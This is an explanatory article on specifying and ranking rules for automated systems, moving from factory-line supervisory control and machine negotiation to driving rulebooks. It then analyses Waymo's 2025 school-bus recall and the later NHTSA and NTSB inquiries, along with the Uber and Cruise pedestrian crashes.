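*Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays* (2023) deals with messages that arrive late or not at all. In its example, every part goes through machine A, then B, then A again. Robot 1 loads A and moves the part to B. Robot 2 moves it back to A and then returns it to the conveyor. If robot 1 loads a new part while B is still busy, both parts are stuck, since each needs the machine that the other occupies. Each machine holds one part, so the limit is again the total capacity minus one, or one part.

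Robot 1 therefore has to wait for a message that robot 2 has taken the finished part away. If its rule is to wait until the message arrives, a late message only causes a delay, but if its rule is to load a new part unless a message tells it to wait, a late message can cause a deadlock. The first rule is safer, but robot 1 will wait forever if the message is lost and not resent.

Local rules can also make it easier to expand a line. *On Scalable Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (2017) considers a transfer line with several machines of each kind. It treats machines of the same kind as interchangeable, so the size of the supervisor does not depend on how many there are. Each machine gets its own local controller, and the factory can add more machines without repeating the synthesis.

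### Machines that negotiate

In all of these designs, engineers fix the rules in advance. Machines can instead negotiate who does which job. The classic method is the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980. One program announces a task, others reply with bids, and the program that announced the task awards it to the best bidder.

Suppose a part needs milling. Mill 1 has 8 minutes of work waiting and needs 4 minutes for this part, so it bids 12 minutes. Mill 2 is idle, but it needs 5 minutes to change its tool and 6 for the part, so it bids 11 minutes and wins. If the next part needs the old tool, mill 2 has to spend another 5 minutes changing back. The bid did not include those 5 minutes. It measured how soon one part would be ready, as a proxy for what the whole workshop needed.

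No single program in such a factory needs a model of the whole line, but each machine still needs a good deal in writing:

- the operations it can perform
- a formula for calculating its bids
- the conditions under which it must not bid
- what happens to work it has accepted if it breaks down

All the machines also need the same definitions. If one counts a part as ready when the cutter stops and another only when the part reaches the next buffer, their bids aren't comparable.

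Negotiation alone doesn't prevent the deadlock on the transfer line. When part D comes up, machine 1 is idle and buffer 1 has a free slot, so machine 1 can offer an early finish and win the job. D then becomes the fourth part in the loop. One solution is to use three tokens. Machine 1 needs a token to take a part, and the test unit releases the token when it accepts the part. Factories that limit work in progress with a fixed number of cards use the same idea.

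DaimlerChrysler tried negotiation around 2000 on a cylinder-head line in Stuttgart. Workpieces auctioned their next operation to the machines, and a machine stopped bidding when too many workpieces had piled up at it. Engineers still had to write this rule, which served the same purpose as the tokens.

Large robot fleets now mostly rely on central coordination. Under VDA 5050, a German industry standard for communication with automated factory vehicles, a central system sends each vehicle a route and releases the route section by section. The vehicle controls its own steering and braking but must not drive beyond the last released section, so the central system sets the order in which vehicles go. Amazon, which had a million warehouse robots by mid-2025, introduced an AI model called DeepFleet that year to coordinate their routes, and expected it to improve their travel time by 10%. Amazon's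 estimate doesn't show how well the robots would have done by negotiating routes with each other.

Negotiation's advantage is greatest when a factory changes often, because a new machine can join by announcing what it can do. But if the factory adds a second copy of machine 1 to the transfer line and gives it three tokens of its own, the system can allow six parts into a loop that has room for only four.

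## Ranking driving rules that conflict

A production line can usually obey all its safety rules by waiting, but a car at speed sometimes can't obey every rule at once, so its software has to rank them. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) gives two examples from real roads. A Waymo car left its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, which put a person's safety before lane keeping. Hardly anyone would dispute that ranking. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put the passengers' comfort before staying on the correct side of the road.

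A rulebook is a way to write down such priorities. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

### Rules that measure violations

In a rulebook, a rule r gives every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if x complies fully and grows with the severity of the violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not only the car's.

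How a rule measures violations matters most when the car has to break it. Suppose a rule scores any speeding as 1 and no speeding as 0. Once the car has exceeded the limit, this rule gives it no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

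The rulebook then orders the rules. It can put one rule above another, give both the same rank or leave them unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranking rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

x can rank at least as high as y despite being worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues prove that this ranking never produces a cycle in which a is better than b, b is better than c and c is better than a.

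In their main example, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The rulebook ranks not getting blocked highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle are in between, unranked against each other. Path b beats path a because it does better on the top rule and worse only on length. Paths c and d beat a on the top rule too, although they also leave the lane. Path c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal.

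Paths b and c are not comparable. Path b is worse on clearance, and the two paths tie on the only rule ranked above it, so b cannot rank above c. Path c is worse on lane keeping and, for the same reason, cannot rank above b. Path b is not comparable with d either. The planning software may therefore choose b or c, but never a or d.

Censi and colleagues deliberately left this open to give developers freedom over details that rulebook writers don't care about. A developer can settle it by adding one priority. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a. When Censi's team tested both versions with nuTonomy's planner, the first kept the car in its lane close to a stationary vehicle, and the second moved it over the line to leave more room. Most people would care about this choice if the obstacle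 were a cyclist.

Rulebooks can also account for blame. Censi and colleagues gave the planner a scene in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 m to stop. With a single collision rule that counts impact speed, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Censi and colleagues describe accepting a faster impact to avoid fault as the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

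### Weighted sums and strict rankings

The usual alternative to a rulebook is a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds the results. For example, a car may be stuck behind a cyclist, with five more cars queuing behind it. The car should leave 1.5 m when it passes, but there is room for only 1 m. Passing half a metre too close adds 100 points to the sum, and each queuing car adds 1 point for every second it waits. If waiting would hold up the five cars for 30 seconds, it would add 150 points, so the car squeezes past the cyclist. Making the cyclist's weight ten times as large doesn't remove the problem, because the car would still squeeze past if 34 cars faced the same 30 seconds.

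In a strict ranking, a lower rule matters only when outcomes tie on every rule above it. If the top rule requires 1.5 m of clearance when passing a cyclist, no queue behind the car is long enough to justify passing closer. The car stays behind the cyclist even if the road has room for 1.49 m, which is only 1 cm too little.

When rules count only as kept or broken, weights can reproduce a strict ranking. Chang and colleagues give a rule with m rules below it the weight 2ᵐ. Four rules in strict order then weigh 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the first counts for more than breaking the other three together. This no longer works when violations are also measured by size, because a large enough violation of a low rule can outweigh a small violation of a high one.

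Engineers still use weighted sums because they are fast. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built an experimental controller at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It plans a new path ten times a second. A strict ranking would require it to solve several optimisation problems in each of those steps, one for each level of priority. Instead, the controller solves a single problem with four penalties, for safety, traffic rules, comfort and efficiency:

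cost of violations = ρ₁s₁² + ρ₂s₂² + ρ₃s₃² + ρ₄s₄².

Here s₁ to s₄ are the sizes of the violations at each level, and each weight ρ is far larger than the next. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough benefit at a low level can still outweigh a violation at a high one. The median solving time was 28 milliseconds.

Squaring the violations makes this more likely when they are small. If the safety weight is 10,000 and the comfort weight is 10, a safety violation of 0.02 adds 10,000 × 0.0004 = 4 points to the penalty. The controller would allow it to avoid a comfort violation of 0.7, which adds 4.9. Without the square, the same safety violation would add 200 points. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose the squares because they made the solver more reliable.

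The researchers tested the controller on 150 recorded traffic scenes. On average, it followed the safety and traffic rules as well as the human drivers in the recordings did. It did worse on some individual rules, including speed limits, where compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower.

### Comparing a ranking with people's choices

A small experiment suggests that people's choices fit a strict ranking of criteria better than a sum. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) reports 146 votes between pairs of paths seen from above. A strict ranking by trajectory score, then distance from the target, then path length agreed with 84.9% of the votes. Swapping the last two criteria reduced agreement to 72.6%, and an equally weighted sum agreed with 65.1%. But the sum did badly mainly because it produced four ties, which counted as half right. The first two criteria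 never favoured different paths, so the experiment couldn't show which of them people consider more important.

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) built the larger collection of votes by asking several people to compare different ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios. Chang and colleagues used the Reasonable Crowd dataset to test the most extensive rulebook so far, which has 19 rules on matters such as collisions, clearance, speed, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

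Nobody could consider all the ways to order 19 rules. Three rules already have 19 possible orders, of which six rank every pair and the rest leave at least one pair unranked. For 19 rules, there are more than 10³⁵. Chang and colleagues therefore sorted the rules into seven groups and ordered the groups. For the test, they used five of them, from highest to lowest:

1. Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions.
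2. Road compliance, such as staying on the correct side.
3. Safety-enhancing rules, which promote safer and smoother traffic.
4. Social interpretability, which makes the car predictable to others.
5. Precautionary measures against possible later dangers.

For each pair of drives, they used the votes to estimate which one the group preferred. The rulebook ranked that drive higher in 80.9% of cases. A random forest, a machine-learning method trained on the votes, reached 82.3%, and two other methods from the 2021 study reached 78% and 79%. The margins of error are around two points, so a rulebook written without the data did about as well as models fitted to it.

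People also disagree with each other. The median annotator agreed with the group about 84% of the time, and Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's error to this variation. A method could still exceed 84%. The group has only one preference for each pair, so a method could match it every time even if no single person does.

The test also left out the two remaining groups, progress and passenger comfort, because they couldn't be tested with the dataset. The result therefore doesn't show how people weigh safety against progress, a conflict that Waymo's cars handled badly when they drove past stopped school buses.

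### Rankings that depend on the situation

Chang and colleagues then looked for a separate ranking for each scenario, keeping the safety-critical group on top and reordering the other four. Agreement rose to 85.1% when they could swap only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when they could swap any two.

These figures are optimistic because the search used people's preferences to choose each ranking. The search for the 86.0% tried every order of the four groups, so reordering them further would not match more choices. The mismatches in the remaining 14% must have other causes, such as badly defined rules, missing rules or inconsistent votes.

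Tuning changed the ranking for a scenario in which several pedestrians come very close to the car. Under the standard ranking, the car should make an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change, because safety-enhancing rules rank above predictability and the manoeuvre gives the pedestrians more room. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space and an abrupt swerve would have been harder to anticipate. The tuned ranking puts predictability first in this scenario.

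However, changing the ranking may be the wrong fix. If the car itself drives too close to people who are standing still, it should give them more room, but with predictability ranked first, it would hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause, as Censi and colleagues did for collisions. Splitting one rule into two in this way would allow the same ranking to be used in both scenes.

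Other situations seem to need a different order. An ambulance on duty may have to drive against traffic, so progress ranks above road compliance. Chang and colleagues would rank predictability higher in dense traffic, where hesitation confuses others. Keeping a distance becomes more important if the brakes are weak.

The car then needs another rule to recognise each situation, and that rule can also be incomplete. If a car chose its ranking using the dense-traffic threshold from the German dual-carriageway rules, the arrival of an eighth vehicle could change which rule it breaks, even though the road would look almost the same to a human driver.

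### Changing the wording of one rule

The verdicts also depend on how engineers define each rule. Chang and colleagues kept the ranking fixed and reworded one or a few rules at a time.

| Change | Agreement with people | Choices that changed | Comparisons with a new deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Correct side of the road judged by the car's centre instead of its outline | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |
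| Clearance violations added up instead of counting only the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| "Ahead", "left" and "right" judged by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |

The first change shows how a small difference in wording can undo a high rank. Suppose a car 2 m wide drives 90 cm over the centre line. Part of its outline is on the wrong side, which violates the original rule, but its centre is still 10 cm inside its own side, so it does not violate the reworded rule. Road compliance then no longer affects the comparison, and the result depends on lower rules such as clearance. This one change lost two-fifths as much agreement as tuning the ranking for every scenario gained.

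In the last row, a different rule decided 251 comparisons, but only 23 choices changed, so the rulebook often led to the same choice through a different rule. A test that counts only matching choices can't show which rule should have decided, and the wrong rule could lead to a different choice in a new scene.

### When the outcome is uncertain

The original rulebook compares outcomes after the fact. A car that is planning its next move doesn't yet know what the people around it will do, and its own movements can influence them. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends rulebooks to this case. Each rule gets a risk measure, such as the average or the worst possible violation, and a threshold for how much risk is acceptable. Only the excess counts:

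violation = max(risk − threshold, 0).

In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that someone steps into the road whatever the car does, another 0.9% chance that someone would take any slowing as an invitation to cross, and another 1% chance that someone would cross only if the car braked hard. The collision rule measures the square of the impact speed.

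| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Average violation | Worst violation | Effect on lower rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | slight delay |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | delay and discomfort |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 m out of lane |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely but only slightly less severe, so the average violation is almost eight times as high as at constant speed. This result depends on the 0.9%, which Wongpiromsarn chose for illustration. If that figure were below about 0.03%, slowing down gently would have the lower average. The ranking therefore depends on an environment assumption about how pedestrians interpret a slowing car.

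The rules keep the same order throughout. Avoiding collisions comes first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. Yet any of the four manoeuvres can rank best, depending on the thresholds. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car keeps its speed. If it isn't, the car moves sideways when the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 m and brakes when it doesn't. Slowing down gently ranks best only if the collision threshold allows hitting someone at 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. Moving sideways looks harmless partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. In the Romanian incident that inspired the example, a Tesla swerved to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and the car collided with an oncoming one.

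Thresholds remove the main fault of a strict ranking. If the clearance rule allows a shortfall of 5 cm, the car behind the cyclist can pass with 1.49 m, because the choice now depends on lower rules. But thresholds also make all risks below them count as equal. With a threshold of 0.1%, a manoeuvre with a 0.09% chance of a collision ranks equally with an otherwise identical one with no chance of a collision. Adding a rule at the bottom that minimises the remaining risk would fix this without changing any other preference in the ranking.

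Another approach treats near-ties as ties. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) introduces a tolerance to speed up the search for good paths, and the search became more than a hundred times faster. With a tolerance of 100%, a path with a violation of 1.9 on the top rule counts as about as good as one with a violation of 1. This wouldn't help the car behind the cyclist, because the tolerance is proportional to the violation. Waiting involves no clearance violation, so the tolerance would be zero.

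The thresholds can change what a rule means. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) simulates a car merging onto a highway between two others. In order of priority, the rules cover collisions, braking by the car behind, a three-second gap and comfort. The planner works down the list and keeps the paths that are within each threshold. It took 22 milliseconds, not counting the traffic simulations it needed, to find a path that exceeded only the comfort threshold.

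However, the threshold for the three-second rule allows an average shortfall of 2 seconds over the worst tenth of the simulated cases, so a merge that regularly left a gap of only 1 second in those cases would still pass. The collision threshold allows an average overlap of 1.5 cm between the vehicles over the worst 10 of 200 cases, so a merge that caused one crash with a 15 cm overlap would also pass.

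### Who should set the ranking

Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't choose the most important priorities. They think national or global regulations should set the rules and rankings that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They consider only the top ranking of human safety beyond dispute. The debate would have many rules to cover. nuTonomy's software used about 15, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

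Manufacturers could then fill in the details by ranking two rules the regulation left unranked, merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, or adding new rules below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a preference in the original rulebook.

Wongpiromsarn proposes a similar division for uncertain situations, in which a regulator could write a rulebook for judging outcomes afterwards and a designer could add the risk measures and thresholds. But the proof doesn't cover the designer's additions. A threshold can turn a clear preference under a high-ranking rule into a tie, and a lower rule can then reverse that preference. In the pedestrian example, a regulator that fixed only the order of the rules would leave the manufacturer free to choose any of the four manoeuvres. To control the result, the regulator would also have to define how to measure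 the top rules and how much risk is acceptable.

Votes like those in the Reasonable Crowd could inform such a regulation, and they can expose priorities that most people reject. But the annotators faced none of the danger, and those who wanted the car to hold its course might have voted differently if they had been walking beside it.

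## Waymo and the stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, self-driving cars run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, stopped for school buses and then drove past them while children could still be crossing. Waymo traced the fault to two goals that its software had ranked in the wrong order, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

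American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. In Texas, where most of the publicly documented incidents happened, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped.

### A rule to stay and a rule to move

Waymo's cars were supposed to wait for a stopped school bus with its signals on. They also had features to avoid holding up what Waymo calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. That goal is also reasonable, because a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a bus from pulling out.

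Waymo describes these features in words, so the following formulas are only an illustration:

- □ (bus signals on → stay stopped)
- □ (in the way of a priority vehicle → move)

The car can check the first condition by looking at the bus. The second also depends on predicting whether the bus is about to move, because otherwise the car isn't in its way.

| Bus signals on | Car judges that it is in the way | What the rules require |
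|---|---|---|
| no | no | nothing |
| no | yes | move |
| yes | no | stay |
| yes | yes | stay and move |

The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new method sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In those cases, the last row of the table applied and the car drove on.

Both features were in earlier versions of the software, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with this release. Almost everyone would agree that waiting for children should rank above making way for their bus. The software ranked them the other way round, but driving could not reveal this as long as the cars rarely or never met the situation in the last row. Tests of the earlier software would have missed it for the same reason.

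The engineers caused this error by changing the prediction method, without needing to change any rule about school buses. A new method could be more accurate on average and still put cars in situations where two rules conflict, which the old method avoided. To catch the error in advance, someone would have had to test the two rules together, with the signals on and the car classifying itself as in the way, even if the current software never produced that combination.

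### Three possible repairs

Correcting the prediction would have removed the immediate cause but left the wrong order in place, where a later release could expose it. Waymo could also have narrowed the second rule so that a car never counts as blocking a bus with its signals on. Koopman gives a good reason for this in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*: the bus won't move until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals.

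Waymo reported a software update that changes the order of priorities. When a school bus is flashing its lights or has its stop arm out, the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles over appropriately remaining stationary". The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not list.

Changing the order and narrowing the rule have the same effect when the only other vehicle is the bus, but not if an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car. Under the narrowed rule, the car is still in the ambulance's way and may have to drive past the bus. Under the new order, it stays where it is, unless "appropriately" allows an exception. NHTSA raised this kind of question in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), which asked Waymo when a car may pass a stopped school bus and what criteria the software or a remote worker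 uses to decide.

### From the first incident to the recall

Waymo's filing gives the following dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment of the release |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is back in |
| October | Engineers notice that more cars are passing school buses, and find the cause |
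| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covered 3,067 of Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving systems. It was a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so no car had to go to a workshop.

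The rollout ended exactly eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. It knew of no collisions and said the systems for detecting and avoiding people still worked while a car was passing a bus.

NHTSA had begun its own investigation, PE25013, on 17 October, after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes what happened there on 22 September. A car with no safety driver came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. This may be the first case in Waymo's table, although Waymo writes that its car slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA writes that the car initially stopped. NHTSA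 knew of only this incident but considered earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo announced the recall a few days before filing it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said that high safety standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company also said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, told ABC News in an interview carried by Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also had to follow the rules.

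### Incidents that the explanation doesn't cover

The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by 20 November. According to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database, five of them took place in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The fix was still reaching the fleet until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may not have had it yet, and their violations don't prove that it failed.

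The videos are harder to reconcile with Waymo's account. The recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that some cars did this, while others never stopped. Still others drove past the first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. A car that drives past a bus without slowing may have failed to recognise the signals, or recognised them too late, and putting the two rules in the right order would not fix either problem.

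Koopman, a safety researcher who has worked on automated vehicles for about 30 years, concludes that the explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". He adds that the cars that stopped and then drove on generally weren't moving out of the bus's way. This second argument is weaker because the car's prediction was wrong, so its attempt to get out of the way could easily look pointless on video.

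According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's count goes back to the first week of classes in August, about a month before the faulty release was widely in use. Unless the cars in those early incidents already had that release, they passed the buses for some other reason. Most likely, Waymo found and fixed one real fault among several.

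School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Every affected car had received the update almost two months earlier.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

One of the January incidents has a documented sequence of events. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends improvements, is examining it under the number HWY26FH007. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from March, describes the morning of 12 January on East Oltorf Street in Austin:

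1. A school bus stops to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way is the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three other vehicles pass the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sends a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passes the bus.
6. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
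7. The Waymo car drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the car behind it follows.

Nobody crashed. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

The recall concerned cars that put the wrong rule first. In this case, the car stopped and stayed stopped until it was wrongly told that there was no school bus with active signals. Once it accepted this, the rule to stay no longer applied, and driving on was consistent with both rules in the right order. Changing the order could not have prevented this. With the same rules and a correct answer, the car would presumably have waited.

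The engineers had to specify when the car asks for help and what it does with the reply. The published sequence of events suggests that one "No" from a remote worker was enough to send the car past two extended stop arms. This relies on the environment assumption that the worker's answer is correct. The car also asked in a single question whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so it would have had no way to tell which of these the worker meant by "No".

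A wrong "No" could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute. A more cautious design could, for example, require a second worker to confirm a "No", or keep the car still for as long as its cameras detect something like a stop arm. The NTSB has not published what the worker saw on the screen, how long the worker had to answer or what the car's software had detected.

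The NTSB has described the worker's wrong answer but has not determined a probable cause, so the headline of the trade magazine School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding. In the article, Waymo says it will remain a "committed and collaborative party to the investigation". Waymo was also working with the district to study the lighting patterns of stop arms, which suggests that it considered recognising the signals part of the problem. For one four-hour test, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two cars. The district says two or three more violations followed.

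Another incident, two days after the one on East Oltorf Street, involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not published a sequence of events for it.

### Keeping the cars away from the buses

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for four hours each morning and four each afternoon on school days until the problem was solved. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request.

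In the field's terms, the district wanted Waymo to narrow its operational design domain. Koopman likewise argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside that domain as soon as it knew its cars handled them wrongly. He lists several ways to do this besides a daily pause, such as avoiding bus routes at the scheduled times or tracking where the buses are.

He also suggests that the cars could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its signals show. The car would no longer have to judge the signals, the step that may have failed in the January incident. But a bus parked outside its driver's house all weekend would block the street for every Waymo car that could not turn round. The rule would need an exception for parked buses, and the car would need a way to recognise one.

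Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo defended its continued operation in January by saying that its cars met thousands of school buses a week and handled them better than human drivers. Human drivers do break the school bus law. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations by January, and Waymo's 24 were about one in 300 of them.

Koopman instead compares the violations with the number of cars. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, which works out to 12 violations per 100 cars. He puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1 per 100. He also quotes a district police official who said about 98% of people who received a violation did not get a second.

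Neither comparison is conclusive. A robotaxi works for much of the day and probably meets far more school buses than a private car. If it meets twelve times as many, Koopman's figures would give the same rate of violations per bus for both. A better comparison would use the share of encounters that end in a violation, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but no figure has become public.

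### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure is evidently out of date, since the district's count had already reached 24 in January.

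NHTSA's total incident count is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which summarises the regulator's filing, but public numbers allow a rough estimate. Austin had documented 19 incidents by 20 November 2025, presumably nearly all before the rollout ended on 17 November. If NHTSA counted those 19, there must have been about 20 or more later incidents for most of the total to have come after the rollout. The Austin district had reported only five later incidents by mid-January, so the rest would have to come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records. But NHTSA's public summary lists only eight citations from Austin, so it may not have counted all 19.

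The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, while the period since then includes most of a school year. For example, if there were ten incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. People also look harder for a problem once it has been in the news, which may have raised the later count.

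NHTSA's definition is also wider than the defect in the recall. Its questions to Waymo covered any car that passes a bus while the stop arm is out, whether or not the car stopped first. They also covered passing a bus that is preparing to load, for example when its arm has just begun to move. Waymo promised to keep its cars stationary when the lights are flashing or the arm is extended. The fix may therefore not have been meant to prevent some of the later incidents.

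Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if it reflects how the cars drive, but citations are a proxy for violations, because someone has to record the car and issue the ticket, and not every school bus has a camera. Waymo found its first known case by monitoring its cars, and that case never led to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

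By early December 2026, neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had published a cause for the later incidents. In December 2025, NHTSA had asked Waymo for video of each incident, the software version and any contact with a remote worker. If Waymo answered in full, NHTSA could sort the incidents by cause. A car that stopped and then left without contacting a remote worker would suggest that the ranking was still wrong in some situations. If the car never slowed down, the fault is more likely in how it recognises buses and their signals. The East Oltorf Street incident is the only one after the fix with an exchange with a remote worker in the public record, and nobody outside the investigations knows how many others were like it.

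## Crashes and recalls in situations the rules had not covered

Waymo's software had a rule for stopped school buses but ranked it too low. In other incidents, the rules didn't cover the situation or relied on wrong information. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from any crosswalk.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 m away. But Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed. It recognised that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then it waited another second before slowing down. Uber had built in this delay because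 it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the human operator to step in, but the operator was looking at her phone.

The design therefore assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks and that operators watch the road, and both assumptions were false that night. Herzberg was about 22 m away when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to less than 30 km/h. Uber later removed the delay. In a simulation using sensor data from the crash, its revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

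### Pull over or stay put

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which NHTSA registered as recall 23E086, the car braked hard and steered right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her along. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) put the distance at about 20 feet (6 m).

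Cruise had designed its cars to choose between two responses after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. The choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the collision seemed. Reduced to the direction of the impact, the rules might look like this:

- □ (side impact → pull over)
- □ (frontal impact with a person → stay stopped)

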